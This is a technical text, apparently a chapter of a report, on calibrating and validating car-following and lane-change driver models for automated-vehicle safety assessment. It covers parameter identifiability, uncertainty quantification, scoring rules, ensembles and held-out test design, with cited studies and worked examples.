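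Steady following provides no information about the IDM's comfortable deceleration, b, but b affects how hard the model brakes when the car ahead slows. Two IDM drivers who differ only in b, with values of 1.5 and 6 m/s², behave identically in steady following. When they close at 5 m/s on a car 60 metres ahead, with a T of 1.5 seconds, the first brakes at 2.9 m/s² and the second at 1.4 m/s². A least-squares fit to steady following will return a value for b, but that value depends on noise and the search's starting point. In a Bayesian fit, the posterior for b matches its prior if b is independent of the other parameters in the prior. Comparing prior and posterior is a quick way to find parameters about which the data contain no information.

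A study by Adjenughwure and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO shows how much can depend on b. They fitted the IDM to 3,395 following events that drones recorded above a Dutch motorway and 136 from a driving simulator. They then used each driver's fitted parameters to calculate the share of driving time in which the driver kept at least the IDM's desired gap, kept the time gap T and stayed below the desired speed. The median share was 55% on the motorway and 65% in the simulator. For the IDM+, a variant that uses the smaller of the free-road and gap terms instead of combining them, the medians were 38% and 50%. When they refitted the IDM to the same data with an added error term for the desired gap, the median rose to about 90%.

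The range from 38% to 90% therefore reflects differences between models and fitting methods, not between drivers. The highest figure comes with a comfortable braking rate of 6 m/s², the upper limit of the search. Adjenughwure and colleagues consider that rate closer to emergency braking. A driver willing to brake that hard needs less room, so more of the recorded gaps count as safe. The IDM+ figures are low partly because of the model's formula. Behind a car at constant speed, an ordinary IDM driver settles slightly further back than the desired gap, while an IDM+ driver settles at exactly that gap. A real driver who varies around the IDM+ distance therefore falls short of the desired gap about half the time.

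The gap errors are further evidence of the same weakness. They were slightly smaller with the additional term than when the search minimised gap error alone, so the original search had not found the true minimum. The new fit used no extra parameters. It mainly selected parameter values for harder-braking drivers from among those that matched the recordings about equally well. Adjenughwure and colleagues conclude that drivers overestimate their abilities or accept some risk. As they acknowledge, this conclusion assumes that the fitted values are the drivers' real ones. Data from ordinary following cannot confirm that assumption.

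### Everyday driving, near-crashes and real crashes

Only recordings of emergencies show how drivers behave in them, and these recordings are scarce. SHRP2, a US study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors, gathered almost 4,000 driver-years of data but captured only 125 rear-end crashes. The alternative is to construct crashes from milder events. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe, 2022) tested whether constructed crashes resemble real ones.

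The study used 134 real rear-end crashes on German motorways, reconstructed for the GIDAS crash database. It also created crashes from recordings without one by removing the following driver's response. Once the car ahead was braking at 1 m/s², the following car kept a constant speed until impact, as if its driver were asleep. This produced 131 crashes from SHRP2 near-crashes and 378 from everyday driving in the highD motorway recordings. The study then simulated two automatic emergency braking systems in the following car. The basic system brakes when it calculates that braking will soon be too late to avoid the crash. The delayed system waits longer if the driver could still comfortably steer around the car ahead.

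| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Remaining with basic system | Remaining with delayed system | Initial closing speed of 10 km/h or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed real crashes | 134 | 22 (16%) | 34 (25%) | 13% |
| Near-crashes | 131 | 12 (9%) | 20 (15%) | 75% |
| Everyday driving | 378 | 11 (3%) | 41 (11%) | 89% |

Using everyday driving as the source makes the basic system look almost perfect and underestimates the share of crashes that remain by a factor of more than five. Using near-crashes instead still underestimates that share by almost half.

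Most of the difference comes from closing speed. In more than half of the real crashes, the car ahead was not braking but was stationary or moving much more slowly than the car behind. The construction method could not produce such crashes because it started from events in which the car ahead braked.

The near-crashes were more realistic in other respects. The time from the lead car's braking to the impact was similar to that in real crashes where the lead car braked. The near-crashes also gave a reasonable comparison of the two systems. The delayed system left 1.7 times as many crashes as the basic one with the near-crash data, compared with 1.5 times with the real crashes and 3.7 times with everyday driving. Olleja and colleagues conclude that near-crashes can supplement crash data for comparing systems, but that small samples of everyday driving are of little use.

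The comparison has some weaknesses. GIDAS reconstructs only crashes with a suspected injury, and leaving out the mildest crashes widens the contrast. The near-crashes come from US roads of all kinds, so country and road type may explain part of their difference from the German crashes. The sleeping driver, however, is close to a worst case. Olleja (2026) argues in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* that drivers who react late instead of never would have made the constructed crashes even milder. In a later study that Olleja cites, a more realistic driver model roughly halved the average change in speed at impact.

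The choice of data is therefore a safety decision. Everyday motorway recordings mostly show people following one another at similar speeds, so a model fitted to them has to extrapolate when the simulated driver approaches a stationary queue. Crash databases are biased towards severe events. Olleja points to Wu's method, which combines both kinds of data and is meant to generate crashes of all severities, from minor damage to deaths.

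### Whether extra parameters earn their place

When a model does badly in demanding situations, researchers often add parameters. If the search for parameter values is done properly, the extended model will fit the same data at least as well as the original, so a smaller error is weak evidence that the new parameters describe anything real. The evidence is stronger if the data can determine the new parameters' values and if the parameters improve predictions that the fit did not target.

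Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, adds two parameters to the IDM+ to make drivers more cautious as the task gets harder. The measure of difficulty is vT/s, which rises as a driver goes faster or gets closer to the car ahead. The model calculates a third acceleration,

a[1 − (vT/s)^γ / (1 − δ)],

and uses the smallest of the three. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, is the driver's sensitivity to risk, and γ sets how abruptly the driver adapts. With a T of 1.2 seconds and γ = 1, a driver with δ = 0.2 settles 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead at motorway speeds, and one with δ = 0.8 settles 6 seconds behind.

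Kashifi fitted the model to normal and distracted driving in a simulator and to recordings of real traffic, and reports that it explains differences between drivers as well as changes in one driver's behaviour. But T and δ are hard to estimate separately. While the new term sets the acceleration, T and δ affect it only through T^γ/(1 − δ). With γ = 1, a T of 1.2 seconds and a δ of 0.2 give the same acceleration as a T of 0.9 seconds and a δ of 0.4. Only data from moments when the ordinary gap term takes over can distinguish them.

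The new term can also make a driver slow down but never respond late, because the model always uses the smallest acceleration. The formula has no input for a phone call, so it can only represent distraction through different parameter values. The extra parameters may be useful in studies of traffic flow, where it matters that some distracted drivers leave larger gaps, but they do not reproduce the lapses that cause crashes, which a safety assessor needs.

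Punzo and colleagues tested such additions on a much larger scale. They created 800 variants by combining five versions of the IDM with reaction delays, misperception, anticipation, attention to several vehicles ahead and adaptation to difficulty. They fitted each variant to all 109 trajectories and compared the results trajectory by trajectory, because average errors can hide that different models fit different drivers. Among the five basic versions, their own M-IDM fitted best on 57 trajectories, while the original IDM fitted best on 10 and worst on 44.

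Adding attention to several vehicles ahead reduced the M-IDM's error by 20% with two extra parameters. Adding perception errors that vary with the driver's workload reduced it by 34% with ten extra parameters. Combining four kinds of addition reduced it by 81%. These percentages refer only to a variant's error above that of the best fit on each trajectory, so the reduction in total error is smaller.

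The variant that Punzo and colleagues prefer has 17 more parameters than the M-IDM, and the German trajectories last only 40 seconds on average. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings were too short to hold back a part for testing. Overfitting could therefore explain some of the gain. The variant has some independent support, because it was not fitted to road capacity but came close to the measured capacity for all three datasets in simulated queues of cars. The plain M-IDM overestimated capacity for two of them.

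The variants with added human limitations did not produce realistic crash rates. Punzo and colleagues simulated drivers with parameters drawn from the fitted values, following lead vehicles from the recordings. Most variants produced at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million kilometres, or one every 1,000 kilometres, which is about 10,000 times the rate on Italian motorways. Adding attention to several vehicles ahead had improved the fit, but it raised the collision rate roughly tenfold. This may be because the formula averages the distances to the cars ahead, so when one further up the road pulls away, the simulated driver behaves as if the nearest car were also further off.

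The parameters that most affected the fit, especially constant errors in perceived gap and speed, were also most closely linked to collisions. Improving the fit to ordinary driving can therefore make the crash rate worse. Punzo and colleagues recommend treating fit and crash rate as competing goals and searching for parameter values at which neither can improve without worsening the other. That search needs data from dangerous situations, which their 109 trajectories of ordinary car-following do not contain.

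## Measuring the uncertainty of a driver model's predictions

In the cut-in example, a driver who responds after 1.2 seconds ends up 4.7 metres behind the other car. A driver model with the same delay predicts the same gap, but a safety assessor also needs to know how far real outcomes could be from that prediction. A predictive distribution provides this information by assigning a probability to every possible outcome. Analysts then have to compare the distribution with recorded outcomes, because it may be too narrow, too wide or centred in the wrong place.

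### Where the uncertainty comes from

Drivers differ from one another, and each driver's responses vary from one occasion to the next. This variation is aleatory uncertainty, which remains even if the model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's form and parameter values that comes from limited data or knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Simulations that start from a recorded event have another source of error because, as Ting and colleagues point out, recorded positions and speeds are only estimates of the real ones.

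| Source | Example in the cut-in | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between and within drivers (aleatory) | One driver responds after 0.8 seconds, another after 1.6 | Nothing, if the driver is unknown; more data only measure the variation better |
| Uncertain parameters (epistemic) | The average delay comes from a small sample of drivers | More data from situations in which the parameter matters |
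| Wrong model form (epistemic) | The model brakes at a constant rate, but real drivers brake in stages | A better model; more data can reveal the error but not remove it |
| Uncertain starting conditions | The recorded gap is half a metre too long | Better measurement |

Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error from estimating a distribution with a finite number of runs, not these other uncertainties.

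The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model includes. If the model has no information about where drivers are looking, late responses count as random variation. Including glances can explain some of these responses, which leaves less random variation.

A fitted distribution does not capture all epistemic uncertainty. Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* that supposedly automatic fitting methods depend on a lot of manual work that researchers rarely document, such as setting parameter ranges and deciding which parameters to leave out. The fitted distribution is conditional on those choices, so its width does not reflect any doubt about them.

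### Building a predictive distribution

The usual method is repeated simulation:

1. Draw one set of population parameters, such as the average response delay and the spread between drivers, from the posterior distribution that Bayesian fitting produced.
2. Draw one driver from that population.
3. Draw the starting gap and speeds from the range that measurement error allows.
4. Simulate the event, including the driver's moment-to-moment variation, and record the outcome.
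5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 90% of the outcomes form the 90% prediction interval.

Suppose response delays in the cut-in vary between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and the average of 1.2 seconds has a standard error of 0.2 seconds. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so each extra tenth of a second of delay shortens the final gap by 1 metre. Driver variation therefore contributes a standard deviation of 3 metres, and uncertainty about the average contributes 2 metres. Measurement errors of 0.5 metres in the starting gap and 0.3 m/s in the closing speed contribute about 1 metre. If the three sources are independent and roughly normal, their variances add to 3² + 2² + 1² = 14, which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 metres. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the predicted gap of 4.7 metres, from −1.5 to 10.8 metres, where a negative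 gap means a collision.

Using only the best estimate of the average delay and treating the starting conditions as exact would give a narrower interval, from −0.3 to 9.6 metres. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the standard error of the mean final gap from 0.37 to 0.04 metres, but the interval would still be about 12 metres wide. Unlimited data on response delays would remove the 2-metre contribution and narrow the interval to about 10 metres.

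To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the analyst simulates many drivers for each set of population parameters θ and uses the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | θ]).

The first term, the average variance within a parameter set, is the aleatory uncertainty. The second, the variance between the parameter sets' averages, is the epistemic uncertainty. With the starting conditions held fixed, the two terms are 9 and 4 in this example.

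Two mistakes in the drawing steps can distort the result. One is to draw parameters separately when the data only determine them in combination. In the previous section, an s0 of 2 metres with a T of 1.5 seconds fitted a 47-metre gap, and so did 5 metres with 1.4 seconds. Separate draws can instead combine 5 metres with 1.5 seconds, or 2 metres with 1.4 seconds, which produce gaps of 50 and 44 metres that the data do not support. The other mistake is to draw a new driver at every time step. Behaviour then switches between hasty and cautious so quickly that no simulated driver follows too closely for a whole minute.

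Sampling individual drivers requires a posterior for each one, and fitting each driver separately is slow. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) describes a neural network that, once trained, produces a driver's posterior in a single pass.

### Adding a term for the model's own error

The procedure above assumes that the model is right for some set of parameter values. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dropped that assumption by adding a term for model discrepancy, the systematic gap between model and reality that remains at the best parameter values. In a simplified form,

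y(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where x describes the situation (for example, speed and closing speed), y is the recorded outcome, f is the model's output with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is noise. They represent δ as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions in which similar situations have similar discrepancies. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the residuals follow a smooth or correlated pattern, as they do in car-following data.

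Leaving out the discrepancy term δ forces the parameters θ to absorb the model's errors. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) reports that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this leads to biased and overconfident estimates. But if the term is included, the data cannot separate θ from δ. Suppose drivers at 30 m/s keep an average gap of 50 metres. With an s0 of 2 metres, a T of 1.6 seconds fits with no discrepancy, a T of 1.5 seconds fits with a discrepancy of 3 metres, and any other T fits with some other discrepancy.

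The choice hardly matters for predictions of further steady following at 30 m/s, since both versions give 50 metres, but it does matter when the analyst moves to another kind of scenario. A discrepancy learned from steady following contains no information about errors at a closing speed of 10 m/s, because the closing speeds in its data are near zero. The prediction of a Gaussian process with a mean of zero returns to zero far from its data, and its uncertainty returns to whatever width the analyst assumed or estimated from the steady-following data.

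In the cut-in, for instance, the IDM with capped braking finishes 18.8 metres behind the other car. If the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 3 metres in following, the 90% interval for the cut-in is 18.8 ± 4.9 metres. The human driver finished 4.7 metres behind, about 9 metres below the lower end of that interval. The discrepancy term widened the interval by an amount suited to following, which was too little for the cut-in.

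Poor extrapolation is a general weakness. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) concludes that the popular calibration methods work within the range of the observations but perform poorly outside it, and *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) calls extrapolating with a Gaussian process "inherently dangerous".

As a remedy, Li and Xiong propose dividing the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter values and a part that comes from using wrong values. They set the first part's average over chosen regions in advance, at zero if nothing better is known. They used this method to predict how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures well above those in the fitting data. The method depends on parameters that have a true physical value. A response delay arguably has one, which experiments can measure,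 but the IDM's comfortable braking rate is closer to a tuning constant. The fitting data also cannot test the assumed average. A team that wants a discrepancy term for cut-ins therefore needs recordings or experiments with cut-ins.

### Coverage and reliability diagrams

The simplest check of a predictive distribution uses events that the analyst held out of the fitting. Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals:

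coverage = (1/n) Σ 1[l_i ≤ y_i ≤ u_i],

where l_i and u_i are the ends of the interval for event i, and the bracket counts 1 if the outcome y_i lies between them and 0 if not. For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 90%.

Suppose an analyst tests a model's 90% intervals on 200 held-out events:

| Type of event | Events | Outcomes inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 160 | 148 | 92.5% |
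| Cut-ins | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The overall figure matches its target only because intervals that are slightly too wide for car-following offset intervals that are too narrow for cut-ins. Cut-ins make up a fifth of the events but 8 of the 20 misses. The overall figure also depends on the mix of events. If 80 of the 200 had been cut-ins, with the same coverage for each type, it would have been 87.5%.

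With only 40 cut-ins, the data are compatible with a true coverage anywhere between about 65% and 90%. If the true coverage were 90%, eight or more misses would still occur about 4% of the time. The analyst has good reason to suspect the cut-in intervals but needs more events to measure the shortfall. The side on which the misses fell also matters. With symmetric intervals, about two of the 40 cut-ins should end with a gap below the lower limit. If all eight misses were on that side, dangerous outcomes would have occurred four times as often as the model predicted. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) argues for setting intervals separately for each type of scenario.

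A reliability diagram applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. The analyst groups predictions by their stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each group against it. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars in the next lane, the 90% group would appear at 60%, far below the diagonal. Cut-ins in the 2% group were more than twice as common as predicted, but the group would appear at 4.4%, so close to the diagonal that a reader could miss the error. For rare events, a logarithmic scale or a table of counts makes such errors easier to see.

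The diagram also works for intervals, with the stated level on the horizontal axis and the coverage on the vertical axis. A curve above the diagonal means the intervals are too wide, and a curve below it means they are too narrow.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Good coverage doesn't make a forecast useful. An analyst could get exactly 90% by stating an absurdly wide interval for nine events out of ten and an impossible one for the tenth. Scoring rules avoid this by assessing the whole distribution against each outcome. Two common ones, for which lower is better, are

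log score = −log p(y)

and

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here p is the predicted probability density, F is the predicted cumulative distribution, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the prediction. The first term of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between simulated outcomes and the real one. The second term rewards spread; without it, predicting a single value would give the best score. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that the true distribution scores better on average than any other.

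Average position error lacks this property because it only measures the distance between a central prediction and the outcome. For example, it gives the same error to two normal forecasts of the final gap in the cut-in that are both centred on 4.7 metres, even if one has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the other has the 3.7 metres calculated above.

| Real final gap | Forecast | Position error | Log score | CRPS |
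|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m | Narrow | 0 m | 0.92 | 0.23 m |
| 4.7 m | Wide | 0 m | 2.23 | 0.86 m |
| 0.7 m | Narrow | 4 m | 8.92 | 3.44 m |
| 0.7 m | Wide | 4 m | 2.81 | 2.44 m |

Two forecasts with the same central position but different spreads have the same position error, wherever the car ends up. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) both favour the narrower forecast when it is right and penalise it when the car ends up much closer than predicted. The log score penalises it more heavily, which is useful when surprises are dangerous, but it requires a probability density and becomes infinite if the model gave the actual outcome zero probability. Analysts can calculate the CRPS directly from simulated outcomes. It is in metres and equals the absolute error for a forecast with no spread.

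The two kinds of measure can rank real models differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) compares two methods of predicting five seconds of movement from three seconds of history in the highD motorway recordings. One uses an ensemble of separately trained networks, and the other uses a single network with dropout, which switches off random connections for each prediction. The ensemble had a smaller average position error, 0.44 metres compared with 0.54, but a slightly worse log score, 0.51 compared with 0.47. Its intervals were closer to their stated coverage, though both methods' intervals were too wide at most levels. After conformal prediction rescaled the regions using errors on held-out data, both methods' 95% regions contained between 95% and 96% of outcomes.

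### What repeated drives reveal

An ordinary traffic recording shows what each driver did once, so it can't separate a driver's habits from chance. In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used data from an experiment designed to separate the two. Eleven people each followed an automated car up to 12 times as it repeated the same programme of speeds, producing 109 recorded runs. The researchers held out one run at a time and predicted the gap throughout that run, using an IDM with added random acceleration noise. They fitted the amount of noise in four ways.

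| What the fit minimised | Average share of the run inside the 90% band | Simulated spread as a share of real spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the simulated runs | 0.1% | 0% |
| Error of the average simulated run | 1.7% | 2% |
| Error of the closest simulated run | 34.4% | 56% |
| Energy score | 42.1% | 74% |

The first method fails for a mathematical reason. For a simulated outcome X and an independent real outcome Y,

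E(X − Y)² = (μ_X − μ_Y)² + σ_X² + σ_Y².

In the first method, any spread in the simulation, σ_X, adds to the error, so the best fit has no spread, however much real drivers vary. In the second, averaging the runs removes σ_X from the formula, so the fit cannot determine it. In the third, the result depends on the number of runs, because more runs make a close match by chance more likely. In a test with normal distributions and 1,200 time steps, raising the number of runs from 10 to 2,000 more than doubled the best-fitting spread, so the extra runs changed the estimate instead of making it more precise.

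The energy score extends the CRPS to whole trajectories by using distances between trajectories instead of distances between single values. It is strictly proper, and its expected value does not depend on the number of runs. The energy score gave the best results, but the 90% bands still contained the real gap less than half the time.

Too little noise explains only part of the shortfall in coverage. If the bands had been centred correctly and the gaps were normally distributed, a spread 26% too small would still have given about 78% coverage. Most of the rest probably comes from wrongly centred bands. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that adjusting the noise cannot repair structural errors in the model. The bands also came from fixed parameter values, so they left out uncertainty about the parameters.

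The test was fairly easy because the lead car repeated the same programme and the researchers had other runs by the same driver. But all the data come from one site and one pair of vehicles, so 42.1% is not a general estimate for the IDM.

The repeated runs also show that the variation missing from the model is mostly lasting differences between drivers, which accounted for 75.3% of the residual variance. Differences between one driver's runs accounted for the other 24.7%. Drivers' deviations from the model's predictions also last longer than simulated ones. When a driver accelerated more than the model predicted, the excess had a correlation of 0.57 with the excess five seconds later, compared with 0.22 for the model with independent noise.

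A driver model predicts car-following better when the random noise in its acceleration persists from one time step to the next. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, simulated 10-second stretches of car-following from the highD data, 200 times each. They compared noise that was independent at each step with noise that persisted for a time that depended on the traffic situation. Persistence reduced the CRPS for the gap from 4.46 to 3.64 with an IDM and from 2.83 to 1.31 with a neural network. The IDM with persistent noise also had a smaller average gap error (2.4 metres) than the neural network with independent noise (4.5 metres).

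Repeated drives give more reliable uncertainty intervals for a model's parameters than pieces cut from one long recording. Zhou and colleagues simulated data with known parameter values and calculated 95% intervals for them. The intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time when calculated from 12 independent runs, but only 80% of the time when calculated from 100 overlapping 50-second pieces of a single two-minute run.

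### Ensembles and shared errors

A neural network has too many weights for an exact Bayesian fit, so developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several copies of the same network on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Copy m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the ensemble's total variance is

average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m.

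The average of the variances predicted by the model's copies estimates aleatory uncertainty, and the variance between their mean predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each of five copies predicts a driver's gap in five seconds' time with a variance of 4. If their means are 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14 metres, the variance between them is 0.4 and the total standard deviation is 2.1 metres. If the means are 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 metres, the variance between them is 32 and the total standard deviation is 6 metres. The average prediction is 13 metres in both cases, but the wider spread of means in the second suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the prediction.

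Disagreement between the copies in an ensemble is stronger evidence that a prediction is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable. Adding the same error to every copy's mean leaves the variance between the means unchanged, so that variance cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies share. If the training data contain only attentive drivers, every copy may predict a prompt response to a cut-in, which would be wrong for a driver who is looking at a phone.

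Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated the problem on artificial data with a known true answer. In a region where the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the copies agreed on the wrong curve. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was therefore low, and its error was counted as noise. The same could happen with a driver model. If the real variance is 1 square metre and every copy's mean is off by 3 metres, copies that learn their variance from the errors will estimate it at about 1 + 3² = 10 square metres. Developers would conclude that drivers are unpredictable, although a model with the correct mean would remove nine-tenths of that variance.

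Disagreement between the copies also doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of drivers, because the copies differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. When Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 separate samples, the predictions varied more than a 10-member ensemble had indicated. They recommend treating ensemble estimates as lower bounds on epistemic uncertainty.

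Ensembles are still among the best methods. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that they consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, though by less once developers have calibrated the individual networks. Disagreement between the networks can also indicate unfamiliar conditions. In the El Niño forecasting study *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), this disagreement rose with the networks' errors as the simulated climate warmed, while the estimate of aleatory uncertainty became less reliable.

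Developers have to test each model to see whether its copies disagree in unfamiliar conditions, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes for engineering simulations. For a driver model, they can leave all cut-ins out of the training data and check whether the copies disagree most about the cut-ins they predict worst.

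## Testing a driver model on scenarios it was not fitted to

A driver model can predict held-out events well and still fail on the road, because its score depends on which events the analyst held out. If those events closely resemble the fitting data, a good score shows only that the model works under conditions similar to those it was fitted to. A safety assessor also needs to know how it performs with other drivers, on other roads and in more dangerous situations.

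### Choosing what to hold out

The easiest way to split driving data is to assign time steps at random to fitting and testing. This barely tests the model, because each time step is nearly identical to the one before. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found a correlation of 0.934 between successive time steps in smoothed recordings from two Californian freeways. They therefore held out all the data from a fifth of the vehicles for testing.

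*Protocol before progress* (2026) measured the effect of a careless data split using ship tracks, which pose the same problem. When the same vessels could appear in both the training and the test data, a neural network's one-hour forecast error, relative to that of a constant-velocity model, fell by 23%. The network could use what it had learned about particular vessels, which would not help it with unfamiliar ones.

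| What the analyst holds out | What the test shows | How the split can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Whether the model works for other people | Neighbouring cars in the same queue end up on both sides |
| Sites | Whether it works on other road layouts | Two recordings of one stretch of road count as two sites |
| Countries | Whether it works under other rules and customs | One country's dataset is also larger or more varied |
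| Scenario types | Whether it works for manoeuvres missing from the fitting data | Analysts adjust the model after seeing the result |
| The most dangerous events | Whether it extrapolates towards emergencies | Too few events remain to measure a failure rate |
| Styles of automated driving | Whether it predicts reactions to a new ADS | The test drivers have already got used to a similar one |

Held-out recordings can come from the same sites as the recordings used to fit the model. The German highD data, for instance, consist of 60 recordings from only six locations. Splitting the data by country makes results hard to interpret too. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares prediction models trained on data from Stuttgart and from Sunnyvale in California. The Sunnyvale model did much worse in Stuttgart, but it also did worse than the Stuttgart model in Sunnyvale. The smaller and less varied Californian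 dataset was therefore at least part of the cause, and the result in Stuttgart cannot be attributed to driving customs alone.

Analysts can hold out a scenario type by setting the parameters on some scenarios and leaving them unchanged for another. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) does this with an intersection. Analysts can also hold out dangerous events by ranking all scenarios by a risk score and reserving the riskiest. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, built several such splits from about 45,000 scenes in Waymo's data, always reserving about 15% for testing. With a random split, the final position error of five predictors was on average 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. In another split, they reserved the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and deleted those road users before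 testing. The error then rose by 21%, although the deletions should not have affected the prediction. The rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, probably because fewer vehicles were left to hit, so the models would have appeared to improve if judged only by collisions.

Future data can also leak into a model's inputs. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, avoid this by calculating every input from data recorded before the moment of prediction. Smoothing can introduce future data unnoticed. In one of their two procedures, Abassi and colleagues average speed and gap over 15 frames centred on the current one, so the "current" values include 0.7 seconds of future data that a vehicle on the road would not have.

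### Fixing the pass criteria beforehand

Analysts who choose the criteria after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets. They should instead set the criteria beforehand, based on the safety conclusion they want to test. Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that a model needs to be most accurate in the aspects of behaviour that most affect the outcome.

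In the cut-in used throughout, the gap is 25 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² must respond within 1.67 seconds to avoid a collision. If the true delay is 1.2 seconds, an error of 0.1 seconds in the model doesn't change the predicted outcome, but an error of 0.5 seconds can turn a near-crash into a crash. The same 0.5-second error hardly matters when the car ahead is 60 metres away and slowing gently. The error tolerance and the coverage target should therefore differ between scenario types.

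The criteria also determine how much test data the analyst needs. Suppose a model must collide in fewer than 1% of held-out cut-ins in which the human driver avoided a collision. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent cut-ins without a simulated collision. If only 30 are tested, a result with no collisions is compatible with a collision rate as high as about 10%.

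The criteria should set a maximum error as well as a maximum drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, because a model that is already poor may deteriorate little. Navarro and colleagues tested a crude predictor that receives neither the map nor the other road users' movements. When the irrelevant road users were removed, its performance fell less than that of three of the four advanced models, but its errors were far larger than theirs.

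### Checking the manoeuvre before the margins

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) proposes comparing models with human drivers in two stages. At the tactical stage, analysts check which manoeuvre the model chooses, such as changing lanes or staying behind the car ahead. At the operational stage, they check how it carries out the manoeuvre, including its timing and safety margins. They apply the operational stage only to manoeuvres that people also perform, and assess each kind separately, because a model that follows at a good distance may still change lanes at the wrong moment.

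An average position error does not separate frequent small errors from rare large ones. Suppose model A is 1 metre off in each of 100 lane changes and never collides. Model B is exactly right in 90 but 3 metres off in the other 10, and hits another car in each of those 10. Model B's average error is 0.3 metres and its root mean square error is 0.95 metres, both lower than model A's 1 metre.

Siebinga and colleagues tried out the procedure on the driver model from a published controller for automated vehicles. The controller plans its own actions by predicting how a nearby driver will respond. The model assumes that this driver maximises a reward,

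R = θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × lane-keeping + θ₃ × staying on the road + θ₄ × distance from other vehicles,

where each term is a fixed formula and the weights θ differ between drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the weights that best explain a recorded drive.

The researchers extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the highD recordings. The search for weights failed on 2,302 of them, leaving 3,279 fitted models, one per lane change. They then started each model from the same position and in the same traffic as the driver it had been fitted to, and supplied it with the exact future movements of the surrounding cars. This was about the easiest test possible, since each model was tested on the lane change it was fitted to rather than on held-out data, so there is no need to try a harder test on a model that fails it.

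| What the model did where the human changed lanes | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the human drivers had crashed or left the road, but 41.7% of the models did. If the failed fits are included, the method reproduced the human manoeuvre in only 24% of the original lane changes.

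The operational stage showed that even the models' successful lane changes were too late. When the cars crossed into the next lane, the average inverse time to collision (TTC) was 0.19 per second for the human drivers and 0.47 for the models, equivalent to TTCs of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. The average time gap to the car ahead was 1.05 seconds for the humans and 0.85 for the models. An ADS that relied on these predictions would drive too cautiously, because it would predict that nearby drivers leave smaller safety margins than they do.

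Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the term for distance from other vehicles, which covered an area of fixed size around each car. When a human driver moved into that area to change lanes, the model could fit this behaviour only with a low weight on collision avoidance. With that weight, nothing in the model favoured a lane change, so it stayed in its lane and hit the car ahead. Hand-picked weights would probably have produced a badly timed lane change instead, so fitting the weights made the effects of a poor formula worse.

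The result does not show that inverse reinforcement learning fails in general. The model planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, whereas a driver who pulls out to pass a distant lorry benefits much later. The test was also limited because every recorded driver changed lanes, so a model that always changed lanes would have scored perfectly at the tactical stage. Abassi and colleagues ran a fuller test that included drivers who stayed in their lane, with 502 unseen drivers and three possible outcomes: left, right or no change. The lane-change rule MOBIL achieved a balanced accuracy of 37.6%, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, while their own model reached 67.4%.

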